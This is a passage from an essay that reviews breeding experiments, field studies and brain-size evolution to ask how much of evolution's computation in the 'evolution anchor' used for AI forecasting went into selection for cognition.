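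The large-brained lines had smaller guts, especially the males, and produced fewer offspring. This fits Aiello and Wheeler's expensive-tissue hypothesis, that animals offset the energy demands of a large brain by shrinking another organ that uses a lot of energy. In *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity*, large-brained females also grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. They did not make up for the smaller gut by feeding more eagerly or digesting food more efficiently than small-brained females. Aiello was wary of extending the result beyond guppies, and told National Geographic, for *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, that she wanted to see similar experiments in mammals such as mice.

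*Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that when researchers exposed the lines to predators, large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones, but brain size made no difference to male survival. Males from the large-brained lines also had more developed sexual traits, which may have made them easier to spot and cancelled out the benefit of a larger brain.

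A larger brain therefore improves some parts of fitness and reduces others. In a pool without predators, a female from the small-brained lines would probably leave more descendants, because she grows faster and has more young. With enough predators, a large-brained female could leave more. The experiments do not show how many predators that would take.

### Fruit flies that had to learn

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, used a design closer to natural selection. They kept the flies in conditions where good learners would leave more offspring, rather than scoring individual flies. Any disadvantages of learning would reduce the number of offspring.

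The flies came from a stock of 2,000 caught in Basel. Eight populations were selected for learning and eight served as controls. In each generation, 150 adults from each population spent nine hours in a dark cage, where they could lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, one jelly contained quinine, a bitter chemical that flies avoid. The researchers then replaced both jellies with fresh ones without quinine, and did so again three hours later. They bred the next generation from 250 eggs laid during the last three hours on the fruit that had never been bitter. A fly that still avoided the formerly bitter fruit therefore laid more of its eggs where they could be chosen for breeding.

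The researchers put the quinine in the pineapple in odd-numbered generations and in the orange in even-numbered ones, so an inborn taste for one fruit gave no lasting advantage. They bred the controls from eggs laid on the same fruits but never gave them quinine.

Flies could also succeed by laying more eggs on both fruits, and a better memory that greatly reduced egg-laying would not have spread. Even so, the flies evolved better learning. At the start, quinine in the first three hours had no detectable effect on where the flies laid eggs later. From about generation 15, the selected flies reliably preferred the right fruit, and most of the improvement came within the first 20 generations. Mery and Kawecki estimated that by generation 23, better learning gave the selected flies a 15% fitness advantage over the controls under these conditions.

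Later tests showed that selection had made the flies learn faster and remember for longer without raising the strongest preference that training could produce. The selected flies changed their preference after a single 45-minute exposure to a bitter jelly, while the controls needed between 135 and 225 minutes in total. When both groups had trained long enough to show equally strong preferences, the selected flies still avoided the bitter fruit three hours later, but the controls showed no sign of remembering after two hours. After 315 minutes of training, the controls' preference was as strong as that of the selected flies.

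### What better learners lose

Flies bred for learning ability competed less well as larvae when food was scarce. Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, put ten eggs from one of their selected or control lines in a vial with ten eggs from a standard white-eyed strain, then counted how many of each survived to adulthood. With plenty of yeast, the selected and control lines did equally well. With less yeast, the control larvae competed better. To check that this was not due to inbreeding in small populations, the researchers crossed the selected lines with one another and the control lines with one another, and the difference remained. Since the larvae had not yet been trained on anything, the handicap did not depend on using the ability to learn.

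Using the ability had a separate harmful effect. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, kept flies on little food for 24 days and made some of them learn every day, switching which fruit was made bitter with quinine each time. From about day 12, selected flies with daily lessons laid fewer eggs than flies from the same lines without lessons. The lessons had no such effect on the control lines, so the quinine itself was unlikely to be the cause. Mery and Kawecki suggested that learning and storing memories may use energy that would otherwise go into eggs, or that conflicting memories may have built up until both fruits seemed bad places to lay. Late in the experiment, the selected lines that still learned best also had the largest drop in egg-laying, though this correlation rests on only five lines.

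Learning also trades off against lifespan. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies bred for learning had shorter lives, and that flies bred for long life were almost 40% worse at learning when young, though this deficit disappeared with age. The trade-off between learning and larval competition also appears when flies evolve on poor food. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) found that flies became worse learners after adapting to poor food for many generations. In a separate experiment, *Adaptation to Abundant Low Quality Food Improves the Ability to Compete* found that larvae that evolved on such food became better at competing for scarce food.

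That second paper also gives a reason to doubt that the larval handicap is specific to learning. In earlier experiments, flies selected for fast development, or for resistance to pathogens or parasitoid wasps, also lost competitive ability. Some of the handicap may come from strong selection on any trait that does not help a larva feed.

Another species didn't show the same tradeoffs. *What are the costs of learning?* compared parasitoid wasps bred for fast learning with unselected controls. The fast learners lived as long, stored as much fat, grew as large and laid as many eggs. The only hint of a disadvantage was that the fast-learning lines slowly returned to ordinary learning once selection stopped. Natural selection may have been removing a slightly disadvantageous ability. But the ability could also have faded without being disadvantageous if it depended on particular combinations of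 genes, which recombination would break up once nobody was selecting for them.

### Environments that favour learning

The basic fly experiment favored learning by changing the best choice every generation. Dunlap and Stephens (2009) varied both how reliable a fly's experience was and how predictable the best choice was across generations. Dornhaus's point in the previous section, that learning does not evolve where cues are too unreliable, is based on this work.

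Their 2014 follow-up tested what kind of learning evolves. For dozens of generations of flies, they paired a bad taste with either a colour or a smell. According to *Origins of Knowledge*, the reliability of each association shaped what the flies became good at learning. The flies evolved to be better at a particular kind of learning, which is a much narrower result than a general improvement in learning.

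Unexpectedly, learning can also evolve where the right choice never changes. In the last experiment of his thesis, Mery bred flies from eggs laid on the same fruit in every generation, so an inborn preference would have been enough. Populations that could also use quinine as a cue for which fruit to avoid evolved better learning, despite its drawbacks. Where pineapple was always the right choice, these populations also evolved a stronger inborn preference for it than flies that had no cue to learn from.

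Mery explained the effect through the selection differential, the S in the breeder's equation. Suppose flies with a slight inborn liking for pineapple also learn to prefer it more strongly. A small genetic difference then produces a larger difference in how many eggs flies lay on the right fruit, so selection on the inborn preference is stronger. If learning brings every fly to the right fruit whatever its genes, it hides the genetic differences and slows the evolution of the preference. A stable environment can therefore favour learning for a while, until inborn behaviour catches up.

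Populations can adapt to unpredictable conditions by changing their life history, without evolving better learning. *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, published in December 2025, compared fruit flies that evolved under predictable or random changes in temperature. Predictable changes improved survival in the heat, and random ones changed how the flies reproduced. The experiment did not measure learning.

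### Why animals leave the variation unused

If a few generations of selection can produce better learners, it is puzzling that wild animals are not better learners already. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* lists three possible reasons why a trait stays the same over time. Selection may not favour an increase in the trait, there may be no additive genetic variation for selection to act on, or the disadvantages of increasing it may outweigh the benefits.

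The breeding experiments count against a simple lack of genetic variation as the explanation, at least in the species tested. Both remaining explanations imply that better learners in the wild do not, on average, leave more descendants. Kawecki suggests in *Evolutionary ecology of learning* that trade-offs with larval competition and ageing are one reason why fruit flies have not evolved to their full learning potential.

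This affects what share of the evolution anchor counts as selection for cognition. When the benefits and drawbacks of learning balance in a population, selection still removes mutations that damage the brain, but it doesn't make the average animal smarter. The 10^41 FLOP estimate still includes all the computation in those brains. A developer training a system on a cognitive objective can keep improving it past the point where better learning would cause a fly's larvae to starve.

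But in the first 20 generations, the flies were using up genetic variants that a much larger wild population had accumulated over a long time, so their progress doesn't show how fast evolution would go without the drawbacks of better learning. Once those variants run out, progress depends on new mutations. Suppose that 1,000 genes affect learning, that each gene copy has a one-in-a-million chance per generation of mutating to a better variant, and that each better variant has an s of 0.01. By the formula in the previous section, 4Nμs, a population of 150 would fix one such variant about every 170 generations, while a population of 10,000 would fix one every two or three generations.

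Both programmes slowed down early. The gap between the guppy lines grew by about 4.5 percentage points per generation over the first two generations, but by about 2.3 points per generation over the next two. The flies made little progress after generation 32. An accidental insecticide poisoning at generation 27 had cut one population to about 20 adults, and Mery and Kawecki suspended selection for five generations to let the flies recover. They thought the later slowdown was probably due to lost genetic variation. These experiments can't show whether a larger population under the same selection would have kept improving for hundreds of generations.

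Adding up the gains of different populations may not work either. When Mery crossed the selected fly lines, the offspring responded to training about 40% less than the original lines had, though he had tested the original lines in other generations. This suggests strong epistasis, where the effect of a gene variant depends on the variants of other genes. Different lines may have improved through different combinations of variants, which crossing then broke up. The breeder's equation leaves out such effects, so it could overestimate how much further selection would go.

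### From the laboratory to general intelligence in the wild

These experiments give mixed evidence that selective breeding produced anything like general problem-solving. The selected flies transferred their skill to apple and tomato jellies, and in unpublished tests they also learned better when the reinforcer was sugar, so the improvement went beyond a reflex about two fruits. But Mery and Kawecki wrote in 2002 that they couldn't yet say how specific the improvement was, and all of these tasks involve linking a food to a good or bad taste. The colour and smell experiment suggests that even this kind of learning can evolve separately for different cues. The guppies' extra neurons helped in a maze but did not predict how the fish dealt with repeated reversals. None of these tests measures anything close to the abstract reasoning that Shulman and Bostrom had in mind.

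Flies seem to use learning outside small cages. In *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions*, Zrelec, Zini and colleagues (2013) taught flies that apple-flavoured food tasted good and orange-flavoured food bad, or the reverse, then released them in a large greenhouse with scented traps. Flies that had learned to like apple were more likely to go to the apple smell than flies with the opposite training, so learning can affect what a fly finds to eat. The researchers did not count the flies' surviving offspring, so the fitness benefit is unknown.

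The drawbacks are even harder to apply to wild animals, because they depend on food. The larval handicap was undetectable when yeast was plentiful, and egg-laying fell in flies that the researchers had deliberately kept hungry. Wild larvae often crowd into small patches of short-lived food, so the handicap could be serious there. The large-brained guppies had fewer offspring despite being fed six days a week, and their smaller guts would presumably matter more in a stream where food runs short. However, laboratory fish have few chances to benefit from a better brain. *Divergence in brain size and brain region volumes across wild guppy populations* found that wild populations also differ in brain size. But fish from different streams differ in both genes and growing conditions, and habitat can change a brain within a single lifetime.

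## Whether cleverer animals leave more offspring in the wild

Field biologists look for selection on cognition by testing individual animals and then recording how long each one lives or how many young it raises. A 2025 review by Madden, Ellis and colleagues, *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, covered 45 such studies, which reported 211 relationships between a test score and some part of fitness. Of these, 149 (71%) were not statistically significant. Among the other 62, better performers had higher fitness in 48 and lower fitness in 14.

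These are counts of significant results, so they do not measure the size of cognition's effect. The reviewers planned a meta-analysis to pool the effect sizes but dropped it because they doubted that the answer would be robust. If cognition never affected fitness and researchers reported every test, using the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about 11 significant results, five or six in each direction. The 48 positive results are far more than chance would explain, and the 14 negative ones are also more than it would explain.

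Selective reporting could explain part of the excess. In the review, larger studies were less likely to report a significant link, as one would expect if small studies get published mainly when they find one. None of the 45 teams had registered an analysis plan in advance.

### How to test a wild animal

In a typical test, a bird has to learn which of several covered wells hides food, and its score is the number of mistakes it makes before it learns. A hungry bird may try harder than a well-fed one, and a bold bird may approach the apparatus sooner. Evans, Smith and Raine (2017), in *Fast learning in free-foraging bumble bees*, warn that problem-solving tasks may measure persistence or strength instead of cognition. Researchers also don't know what wild animals have already learned, and a bird that already associates blue with food has an advantage if the food is under a blue cover.

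Good condition can produce a link between cleverness and number of offspring even if learning doesn't help animals reproduce, because a well-fed animal may both concentrate better and survive longer. Healy (2025), in *Demonstrating the reproductive consequences of cognition*, argues that body size and condition contribute most to reproductive success, which makes any effect of cleverness hard to detect.

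Some tests also give inconsistent scores. Repeatability is the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between individuals. Among the Australian magpies described below, it was between 0.81 and 0.98 when researchers retested the birds on altered versions of the same tasks. For pheasants, *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits* gives only 0.04 to 0.26 across related tasks. Noise in the scores multiplies their correlation with fitness by the square root of the repeatability, so in pheasants the measured correlation would be between a fifth and a half of the true one.

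Small samples make weak effects even harder to find. A team needs about 85 animals for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between score and fitness, and about 780 for a correlation of 0.1. According to *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition*, most studies last two or three years and have few animals, so they can miss selection that is weak or depends on rare events. No breeding measure in the 2025 review covered a whole lifetime, and the closest counted the young that reached independence in a single year.

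### Better performers that lived longer or bred more

Cole, Morand-Ferron and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive ability influences reproductive life history variation in the wild*, briefly took 468 wild great tits into captivity, gave them a new problem to solve, and followed their breeding after release. Females that solved the problem laid larger clutches but also deserted their nests more often, and Cole and colleagues concluded that there was little or no overall selection on problem-solving. Clutch size alone would have looked like good evidence that selection favours cleverness.

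Ashton, Ridley and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive performance is linked to group size and affects fitness*, tested 56 wild magpies from 14 groups in Western Australia on four tasks. The birds had to reach around a transparent barrier to get food, learn which colour of lid hid cheese, switch when the rewarded colour changed, and remember which of eight wells held food. Birds that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for about 65% of the variation in scores. Females with higher scores on this factor hatched more clutches a year, fledged more young, and had more young survive to independence.

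The breeding result comes from only 22 females. The researchers could not include males, because more than 82% of chicks have a father from outside the group. Magpies in larger groups also scored higher, but the link between score and breeding held independently of group size. Age is a bigger worry. Magpies can live for 25 years, and Ashton and colleagues left age out because they didn't know when most of the females had hatched. If both test scores and breeding success change with age, the two could be correlated without one causing the other.

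Age did matter in a similar study of southern pied babblers, which also breed cooperatively. Soravia, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, gave 38 wild babblers a battery of tests. General performance fell as females got older, and better performers tended to have lower fledging success, the opposite of the magpie result.

The best evidence for selection on cognition comes from mountain chickadees in the Sierra Nevada. Each autumn, a chickadee hides tens of thousands of food items and depends on finding them to survive the winter. Vladimir Pravosudov's group at the University of Nevada, Reno, fits the birds with electronic tags and hangs up arrays of eight feeders, each with a door that opens only for certain birds. A bird's score is the number of wrong feeders it visits before its own. It gets a seed when it reaches its own feeder, however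 many mistakes it made first, so the test doesn't feed good learners better than bad ones.

Sonnenberg and colleagues (2019) found in *Natural Selection and Spatial Cognition in Wild Food-Caching Mountain Chickadees* that first-year birds that survived the winter had performed better on the spatial task than those that died. About two-thirds of the birds die in their first winter, according to Science News' *Winter work shows it really pays to be a smart mountain chickadee*, so there is ample opportunity for selection. Performance did not change between a bird's first and second winters, so it is unlikely that the survivors did better because they were more experienced.

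In *Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees* (2024), Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues followed 227 birds for their whole lives. Their model predicts a lifespan of 3.1 years for the best spatial learners and 1.2 years for the worst. The link remained among the 178 birds that survived their first winter. The researchers suggest that the best learners may produce 14 more offspring than the worst, but they got this figure by multiplying the extra years of life by an average clutch of seven eggs. They did not count how many of the young survived, and most chicks would die in their first winter.

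The same chickadees also had to learn a new feeder after the researchers switched the old one off, a task called reversal learning that biologists often use to measure mental flexibility. Among 207 birds, performance on this task had no significant link with lifespan and did not correlate with spatial memory. Selection appears to favour the spatial memory that these birds use to find hidden seeds, with no sign that it favours flexible learning in general.

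In other species, too, the link holds only for some abilities or some animals. Thornton and Boogert, in *Animal Cognition*, describe a study of New Zealand robins in which males with better spatial memory raised more young, but females did not. Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, tested 143 mice and found that those with better problem-solving or inhibitory control survived longer, but that a composite measure of general intelligence did not predict survival. Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate*, found that survival among 198 gray mouse lemurs depended on cognitive performance. Heavier and more exploratory lemurs also lived longer, even though the exploratory ones scored worse on the cognitive tests.

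### Slower learners that did better

In *The quick are the dead*, Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018) avoided the problem of unknown experience by raising pheasants from one day old. They tested the birds as chicks and released them on a farm at ten weeks. In 2014 the chicks learned which end of a board held mealworms, and in 2015 they learned which colour marked the mealworms. The researchers then reversed the rule and measured how much each bird improved.

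Of 154 birds, 76 were alive 60 days after release. The survivors had been about 30% slower at reversal learning than the birds that died. In the statistical model, a bird that improved by ten percentage points more than another at reversal learning had about 20% lower odds of surviving. Learning the original rule quickly was associated with higher survival in heavy birds and lower survival in light ones. The reversal effect was similar in size in both years, but when each year was tested separately it was statistically significant only in 2014, so the evidence is weak.

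Madden and colleagues suggest that on a farm with many feeders, a bird might benefit from sticking to one reliable feeder, because wandering exposes it to foxes and other predators. Chicks that reversed quickly were also more exploratory, which is consistent with this explanation. But exploration as a chick did not predict survival, and among birds that survived the season, quick reversers did not visit more feeders. The farm was an unusual environment, with wheat and no shooting, so an unmanaged habitat could have favoured different birds.

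Bumblebees that learned faster foraged for fewer days. Evans, Smith and Raine taught 85 workers from five colonies to associate a colour with food, then tagged them and let them forage outdoors. Forty-nine became regular foragers and made 4,619 trips. Fast and slow learners collected nectar and pollen at about the same rate and made about as many trips a day. The estimated difference in days foraged was three times its standard error. Nearly all the bees foraged until they died, so the fast learners probably had shorter lives, perhaps because learning uses energy, as the fly experiments suggested.

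Colonies reproduce through new queens and males, so a worker bee's lifespan doesn't measure its fitness. Colonies that collect more food tend to produce more of both, so the slow learners probably did more for their colonies. But in an earlier experiment, colonies of slower learners brought back 40% less nectar than colonies of faster ones. Raine and Chittka, who ran that experiment, tested some workers and then watched others from the same colony. They also worked in a city, where the best flowers may be harder to find. Evans and colleagues tested and tracked the same individuals, which is a better way to study individual learning, but their results may not apply to cities.

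A worse memory may sometimes be directly useful. Madden and colleagues cite male prairie voles with neural and genetic traits associated with poor spatial memory. These males get lost, wander further, and meet more females.

### Compared with selection on other traits

*The strength of phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Kingsolver, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2001) collected more than 2,500 estimates of selection from 63 studies of 62 species. More than 80% of the estimates were for body measurements and other morphological traits. The median selection gradient, ignoring its sign, was 0.16, which means that an individual one standard deviation above the average for a trait had about 16% higher or lower fitness. Ignoring the sign inflates the figure, because random error then counts as selection instead of averaging out.

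The chickadee result can be put roughly on the same scale. The best and worst of 227 scores on a bell curve lie about 5.6 standard deviations apart. A 2.6-fold difference in lifespan across that range is about 17% per standard deviation, or a gradient of 0.17. So selection on memory in a species that depends on it to survive the winter is about as strong as typical selection on a body measurement. The estimate uses lifespan in place of offspring, and researchers chose this species because they expected memory to matter.

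Selection this strong can't have lasted long. If spatial memory had a heritability of 0.3, the breeder's equation would predict a gain of 0.3 × 0.17, or about 0.05 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, the average bird would improve by 50 standard deviations in 1,000 generations. The best of the 227 birds is only about three standard deviations above today's average, so something must be cancelling most of the gain.

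One possible explanation, which Thornton and Boogert report, is that chickadees from lower altitudes, where caching matters less, may keep bringing their genes into the high-altitude population. *What Limits Directional Selection?* lists more general ones, including opposing selection on a correlated trait and selection that changes direction. The great tits' deserted nests are an example of an opposing effect. Part of the measured link may also not be genetic. If chicks that eat well grow up with better memories and live longer, the next generation doesn't inherit either advantage.

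A gradient of 0.17 also explains little of the variation in fitness. Suppose half of a population dies before breeding and the survivors all breed equally. Relative fitness then has a variance of 1, and a trait with a gradient of 0.17 explains 0.17², or about 3%, of it. Real survivors differ in how many young they raise, so the true share is probably lower. Under the limit of Hledík and colleagues, selection on memory could then account for only about 3% of the possible gain in information, even in one of the clearest known cases of selection on cognition.

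### Whether selection changes direction from year to year

In 2009, Siepielski and colleagues reviewed studies that had measured selection on the same trait in the same population several times. They concluded that the strength and direction of selection often change. If so, a selection gradient measured in a single season is weak evidence about long-term evolution.

Morrissey and Hadfield (2012) reanalysed the same data and disagreed. Any estimate from a limited number of animals contains random error, which makes selection look more variable than it is. Once they allowed for that error, they found that directional selection was remarkably constant in size and direction. For example, if selection has a constant gradient of 0.1 and a team follows 100 animals a year, half of which survive, the standard error is also about 0.1. The team will then estimate a gradient with the wrong sign in about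 one year in six.

The same mistake is easy to make with cognition. In pheasants, the estimated effects for reversal learning were similar in 2014 and 2015, but a reader who checked only whether they were significant would conclude that selection operated in 2014 and stopped in 2015. In the 2025 review, 69% of the significant links applied only to one sex, one age group or some particular condition, but 66% of the non-significant results were restricted in the same way. These restrictions are therefore weak evidence that selection is patchy, especially since researchers who search through subgroups will sometimes find a link by chance.

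Morrissey and Hadfield did not rule out real changes that the available studies had missed. Rare events could cause such changes. In the earlier example, where a drought comes in one generation out of ten, a three-year study of an animal that breeds annually has a 73% chance (0.9³) of including no drought. It would then detect at most the slight handicap of a better memory in ordinary years.

### What a few living populations can show about half a billion years

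Birds account for 153 of the 211 relationships in the 2025 review, and invertebrates for eight, all from a single species. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP comes almost entirely from animals as simple as nematodes, and none of these studies tested a nematode. Field studies therefore provide almost no evidence on whether most of that computation took place under selection for cognition. They are more useful for estimating how efficient selection is in vertebrates, whose brains are closer to the ones forecasters care about.

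Comparing living individuals also misses selection that has already succeeded. All 227 chickadees learned to find their feeder more often than chance. If ancestral birds that could not learn locations starved, the survivors' descendants no longer differ in that basic ability, and no field study can measure how strongly selection once favoured it. Animals with badly damaged brains are also likely to die before anyone tests them, so these studies miss much of the selection that keeps brains working.

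Madden and colleagues conclude that the weak evidence makes it hard to see how selection could consistently drive cognitive evolution. That is a fair reading of selection over a few seasons, but selection too weak to detect in such studies can still have a large effect over long periods. A selection gradient of 0.001 is 160 times weaker than Kingsolver's median, and a team would need to follow about eight million animals to detect it reliably. With a heritability of 0.3, it would still raise average cognitive ability by one standard deviation in about 3,300 generations, which is a very short time in the history of life for an animal that breeds every year.

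## Which lineages evolved larger brains, and which lost them

Selection too weak for a field study to detect could still cause large changes over millions of years. If such selection had favoured cleverer animals in most lineages for most of that time, elaborate brains would be common. They are rare, and in many lineages the brain has stayed about the same size or shrunk.

### Brains across the animal kingdom

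Sponges have no neurons, and neither do placozoans, flat marine animals about a millimetre across. Jellyfish and sea anemones have nets of neurons throughout the body but no brain. Comb jellies have a net too, though *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* notes that it forms one continuous web instead of separate cells that meet at synapses.

Most other animals have a nerve cord or brain, but it is often tiny. *Independent origins of neurons and synapses* reports a few hundred neurons in nematodes and rotifers (microscopic water animals), 86 billion in humans and 257 billion in elephants. Vertebrates, some arthropods such as bees, and cephalopods such as octopuses and squid have elaborate brains. Some segmented worms also have brains with several distinct parts.

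Zoologists have described about a million species of insects, some 70,000 vertebrates and only about 800 cephalopods. The numbers of individuals are even more uneven, with nematodes outnumbering insects by about a hundred to one on the counts in the first section.

Nematodes probably date back about 500 million years, and their living descendants still have only a few hundred neurons. By the previous section's calculation, worms that bred ten times a year under a selection gradient of 0.001 for extra neurons would have increased their neuron count by 1.5 million standard deviations. So either extra neurons brought no lasting net benefit, or the worms had almost no genetic variation in neuron number. A lack of variation is plausible in *C. elegans*, where nearly every hermaphrodite has exactly 302 neurons.

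Selection could still have improved how those few hundred neurons work. That would count as selection for cognition on the broad definition, but hardly on the narrow one that forecasters care about. Nematode-like animals account for nearly all of Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, so their history matters more to the estimate than any mammal's.

### Which mammals' brains grew

Biologists know most about brain size in mammals, because a mammal's skull fits closely around its brain and a cast of the skull cavity gives a good estimate of the brain's volume. But according to *Digitized endocasts and brains*, changes in how the cortex is organised rarely, if ever, show on a cast.

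In the nineteenth century, Lartet and Marsh proposed that mammals' brains had grown over time relative to their bodies. Jerison later extended the idea to reptiles and birds. Shultz and Dunbar (2010), in *Encephalization is not a universal macroevolutionary phenomenon in mammals*, tested it on 511 species, 212 of them fossils, from six groups of mammals. They dated each species by the first appearance of its genus and compared brain size, adjusted for body size, across those dates. Relative brain size increased over time in primates, carnivores, whales and odd-toed ungulates (horses, rhinos and tapirs), but not in even-toed ungulates or in insectivores such as shrews. The primate slope was about five times the carnivore slope. Within the carnivores, relative brain size clearly increased in the branch that includes dogs and bears, but not in the branch that includes cats.

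The dating is a weak point because Shultz and Dunbar give each living species the age of its genus, so they treat a brain measured in a modern animal as if it were perhaps ten million years old. The fossil sample is also uneven, with only four insectivores. They argue that the uneven sample did not bias their slopes, because living species alone gave similar ones.

Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, fitted a model of relative brain size to a family tree of 1,504 mammal species. The model let the speed of change differ from branch to branch, and they added up the change along the path from the root to each species. If brains had grown more often than they shrank, the species with the most total change would tend to have the largest relative brains, rather than a mix of large and small ones. They found that pattern only in primates,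 carnivores and rodents.

| Group | Shultz and Dunbar | Venditti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Primates | Rise | Rise, the strongest of any group |
| Carnivores | Small rise | Rise |
| Rodents | Not included | Rise |
| Whales and dolphins | Rise | No trend (pooled with even-toed ungulates) |
| Even-toed ungulates | No trend | No trend (pooled with whales) |
| Odd-toed ungulates | Rise | No trend |
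| Insectivores | No trend | No trend |

Whales descend from even-toed ungulates, so pooling the two groups may have hidden a rise among whales. The disagreement over odd-toed ungulates is harder to explain, but Shultz and Dunbar's sample included only 24 species from that group. Both analyses found the strongest trend in primates, and neither found a trend in every group.

In primates, the trend lasted for more than 55 million years. Brain mass increased on over 80% of the branches of the primate tree, while body mass increased on fewer than 65%. Venditti and colleagues conclude that smaller bodies can't explain primates' large relative brain size. Change was fastest on the branch leading to humans, which the next section covers.

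### Ten million years of brawn

For a time after the extinction of the dinosaurs, the brains of many mammals shrank relative to their bodies. Well-preserved skulls from the Paleocene, 66 to 56 million years ago, were rare until recent finds in New Mexico and Colorado. Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues (2022), in *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, combined earlier data with 34 new CT scans, half from the Paleocene and half from the Eocene, which followed it.

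Mammals' brains grew during the Paleocene, but their bodies grew faster, so their relative brain size fell below that of the mammals that had lived alongside the dinosaurs. The brain growth was mainly in regions that control a larger body. Bertrand and colleagues think mammals were filling niches left empty by the extinction, and that body size mattered more than brains for this. The University of Edinburgh's *Mammals put brawn before brains after dinosaurs died out* (2022) reports the team's view that large brains would probably have harmed early placental mammals' chances of survival.

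Relative brain size then rose during the Eocene, independently in several groups, including primates, rodents, carnivores, and odd-toed and even-toed hoofed mammals. Most of the growth was in the neocortex, which integrates the senses and supports higher cognition, and in a region that helps control eye movements. Archaic mammals of similar body mass had smaller brains and eventually died out. Predators evolved larger relative brains than their prey. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that competition intensified as ecosystems filled up, which made better senses and coordination more valuable.

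This fits the theory that the advantage of a larger brain depends on circumstances. For ten million years mammals did not evolve larger brains for their size, even though the devastated world they faced seems to have given them plenty of new problems to solve. When their brains did grow, much of the new tissue served vision, balance and the coordination of the senses. That is information processing, but it is closer to the finely tuned visual system that Shulman and Bostrom set aside than to the abstract reasoning that interested them.

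### How body size distorts the record

Any measure of relative brain size depends on how biologists calculate the brain size they expect for a given body size. Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of mammalian brain size*, used 1,311 living and 107 extinct species to test the usual assumption that brain size scales with body size in the same way across all mammals. They found 30 groups with different scaling relationships, and many of the shifts between these relationships came mainly from changes in body size.

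Seals and sea lions have small brains for their bodies mostly because they evolved a wide range of body sizes in the water. A polar bear weighs about as much as a California sea lion and has a brain twice as large. But the sea lion has 3.6 times as much tissue in regions tied to higher cognition, relative to regions that handle basic bodily and sensory functions. Relative brain size is therefore probably a misleading guide to which of the two is smarter.

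The animals with the largest brains also evolved them in different ways. Elephants' bodies became enormous, and their brains grew even faster. In early toothed whales, both bodies and brains shrank, but bodies shrank faster. Dolphins later evolved larger brains and smaller bodies. Smaers and colleagues do not deny that brain size has something to do with cognition, but they recommend comparing particular brain regions instead of treating every departure from the expected brain size as a change in intelligence.

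Venditti and colleagues propose a simpler explanation for many of the 30 groups. Biologists usually fit a straight line to brain and body sizes on logarithmic scales, but a curve fits better, because brain size rises less steeply with body size among large mammals than among small ones. The slope of a straight line fitted to one order of mammals therefore depends on how big its animals are. The single curve fitted much better than a separate line for each order. That is a weaker test than comparing the curve directly with the 30 groups of Smaers and colleagues, some of which divide a single order.

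Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, found almost the same curve across 4,679 species of vertebrates and insects. For a sperm whale, the straight line predicts a brain of about 12 kg, and the curve predicts about 7 kg. The real brain weighs about 7.8 kg, which is a third less than the line predicts and a tenth more than the curve predicts. Baker and colleagues warn that some of the links biologists have reported between relative brain size and other traits may be artefacts of using the straight line.

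The Paleocene result may be partly such an artefact, since if brain size follows a curve against body size, a shift to larger bodies would look like a fall in relative brain size. But the artefact can't explain all of it, because in the Eocene the modern groups had larger brains than archaic mammals of about the same body mass.

### Lineages whose brains shrank

Bats seem to have evolved smaller brains when they took to the air. On the lines that Smaers and colleagues fitted, a 20-gram mammal that kept the ancestral relationship between brain and body size would have a brain of about 0.9 g, and a 20-gram bat would have one of about 0.45 g. Flight uses a great deal of energy, and a smaller brain is lighter to carry. Venditti and colleagues found that relative brain size changed rapidly on the branch leading to bats, then about 2.5 times more slowly than the mammal average. They suggest that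 flight may limit how far a bat's brain can evolve.

The size of the loss is again uncertain. Bats, shrews and many rodents all lie on lower, steeper lines than the ancestral one, but a single curve relating brain size to body size would produce such lines in small animals even if none of them had lost anything. The change was also reversible, since Old World fruit bats later evolved larger brains. A 100-gram fruit bat has about 2 g of brain tissue, compared with 1.3 g in another bat of that weight.

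The only animals known to have lost their whole nervous system are parasites. *The phylogenetic position of ctenophores and the origin(s) of nervous systems* lists two cases: myxozoans, relatives of jellyfish that have no trace of one, and some parasitic barnacles, which lack one as adults. Their hosts find food and avoid predators for them.

An animal that settles in one place can do without much of a brain. A sea squirt larva swims with a simple brain and sense organs, then attaches itself to a rock and breaks down much of that nervous system. Mussels and clams have no head and only a few clusters of neurons, although they are molluscs like the large-brained octopus.

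Lineages also lose brain tissue when their surroundings make that tissue less useful. Mexican cavefish, which live in darkness, have lost their eyes and have a smaller optic tectum, the part of the brain that handles vision. The extinct goat-like *Myotragus* lived on Mediterranean islands without large predators and had a much smaller brain than mainland relatives of its size. Domestic pigs, sheep and dogs have smaller brains for their body size than their wild relatives. Breeders usually chose tame or productive animals and protected them from predators, so the smaller brains could be a side effect of selection for those traits, a result of weaker selection for alertness, or both.

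These reductions fit the breeding experiments, in which better learners lost out when food was short. They also waste some of the computation in the evolution anchor. Millions of generations of sighted fish helped shape the visual system that cavefish partly lost, and the anchor includes the computation of both those ancestors and the cavefish. But a smaller brain isn't necessarily worse for the animal's way of life. Cavefish have sharper senses of taste and touch than their surface relatives, so selection moved some of their information processing from sight to those senses.

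### Why the largest brains keep getting larger

The largest brains on Earth today are far larger than any that existed 500 million years ago. That would probably be true even if evolution didn't tend to favour larger brains, because brains can get much larger than the smallest ones but not much smaller.

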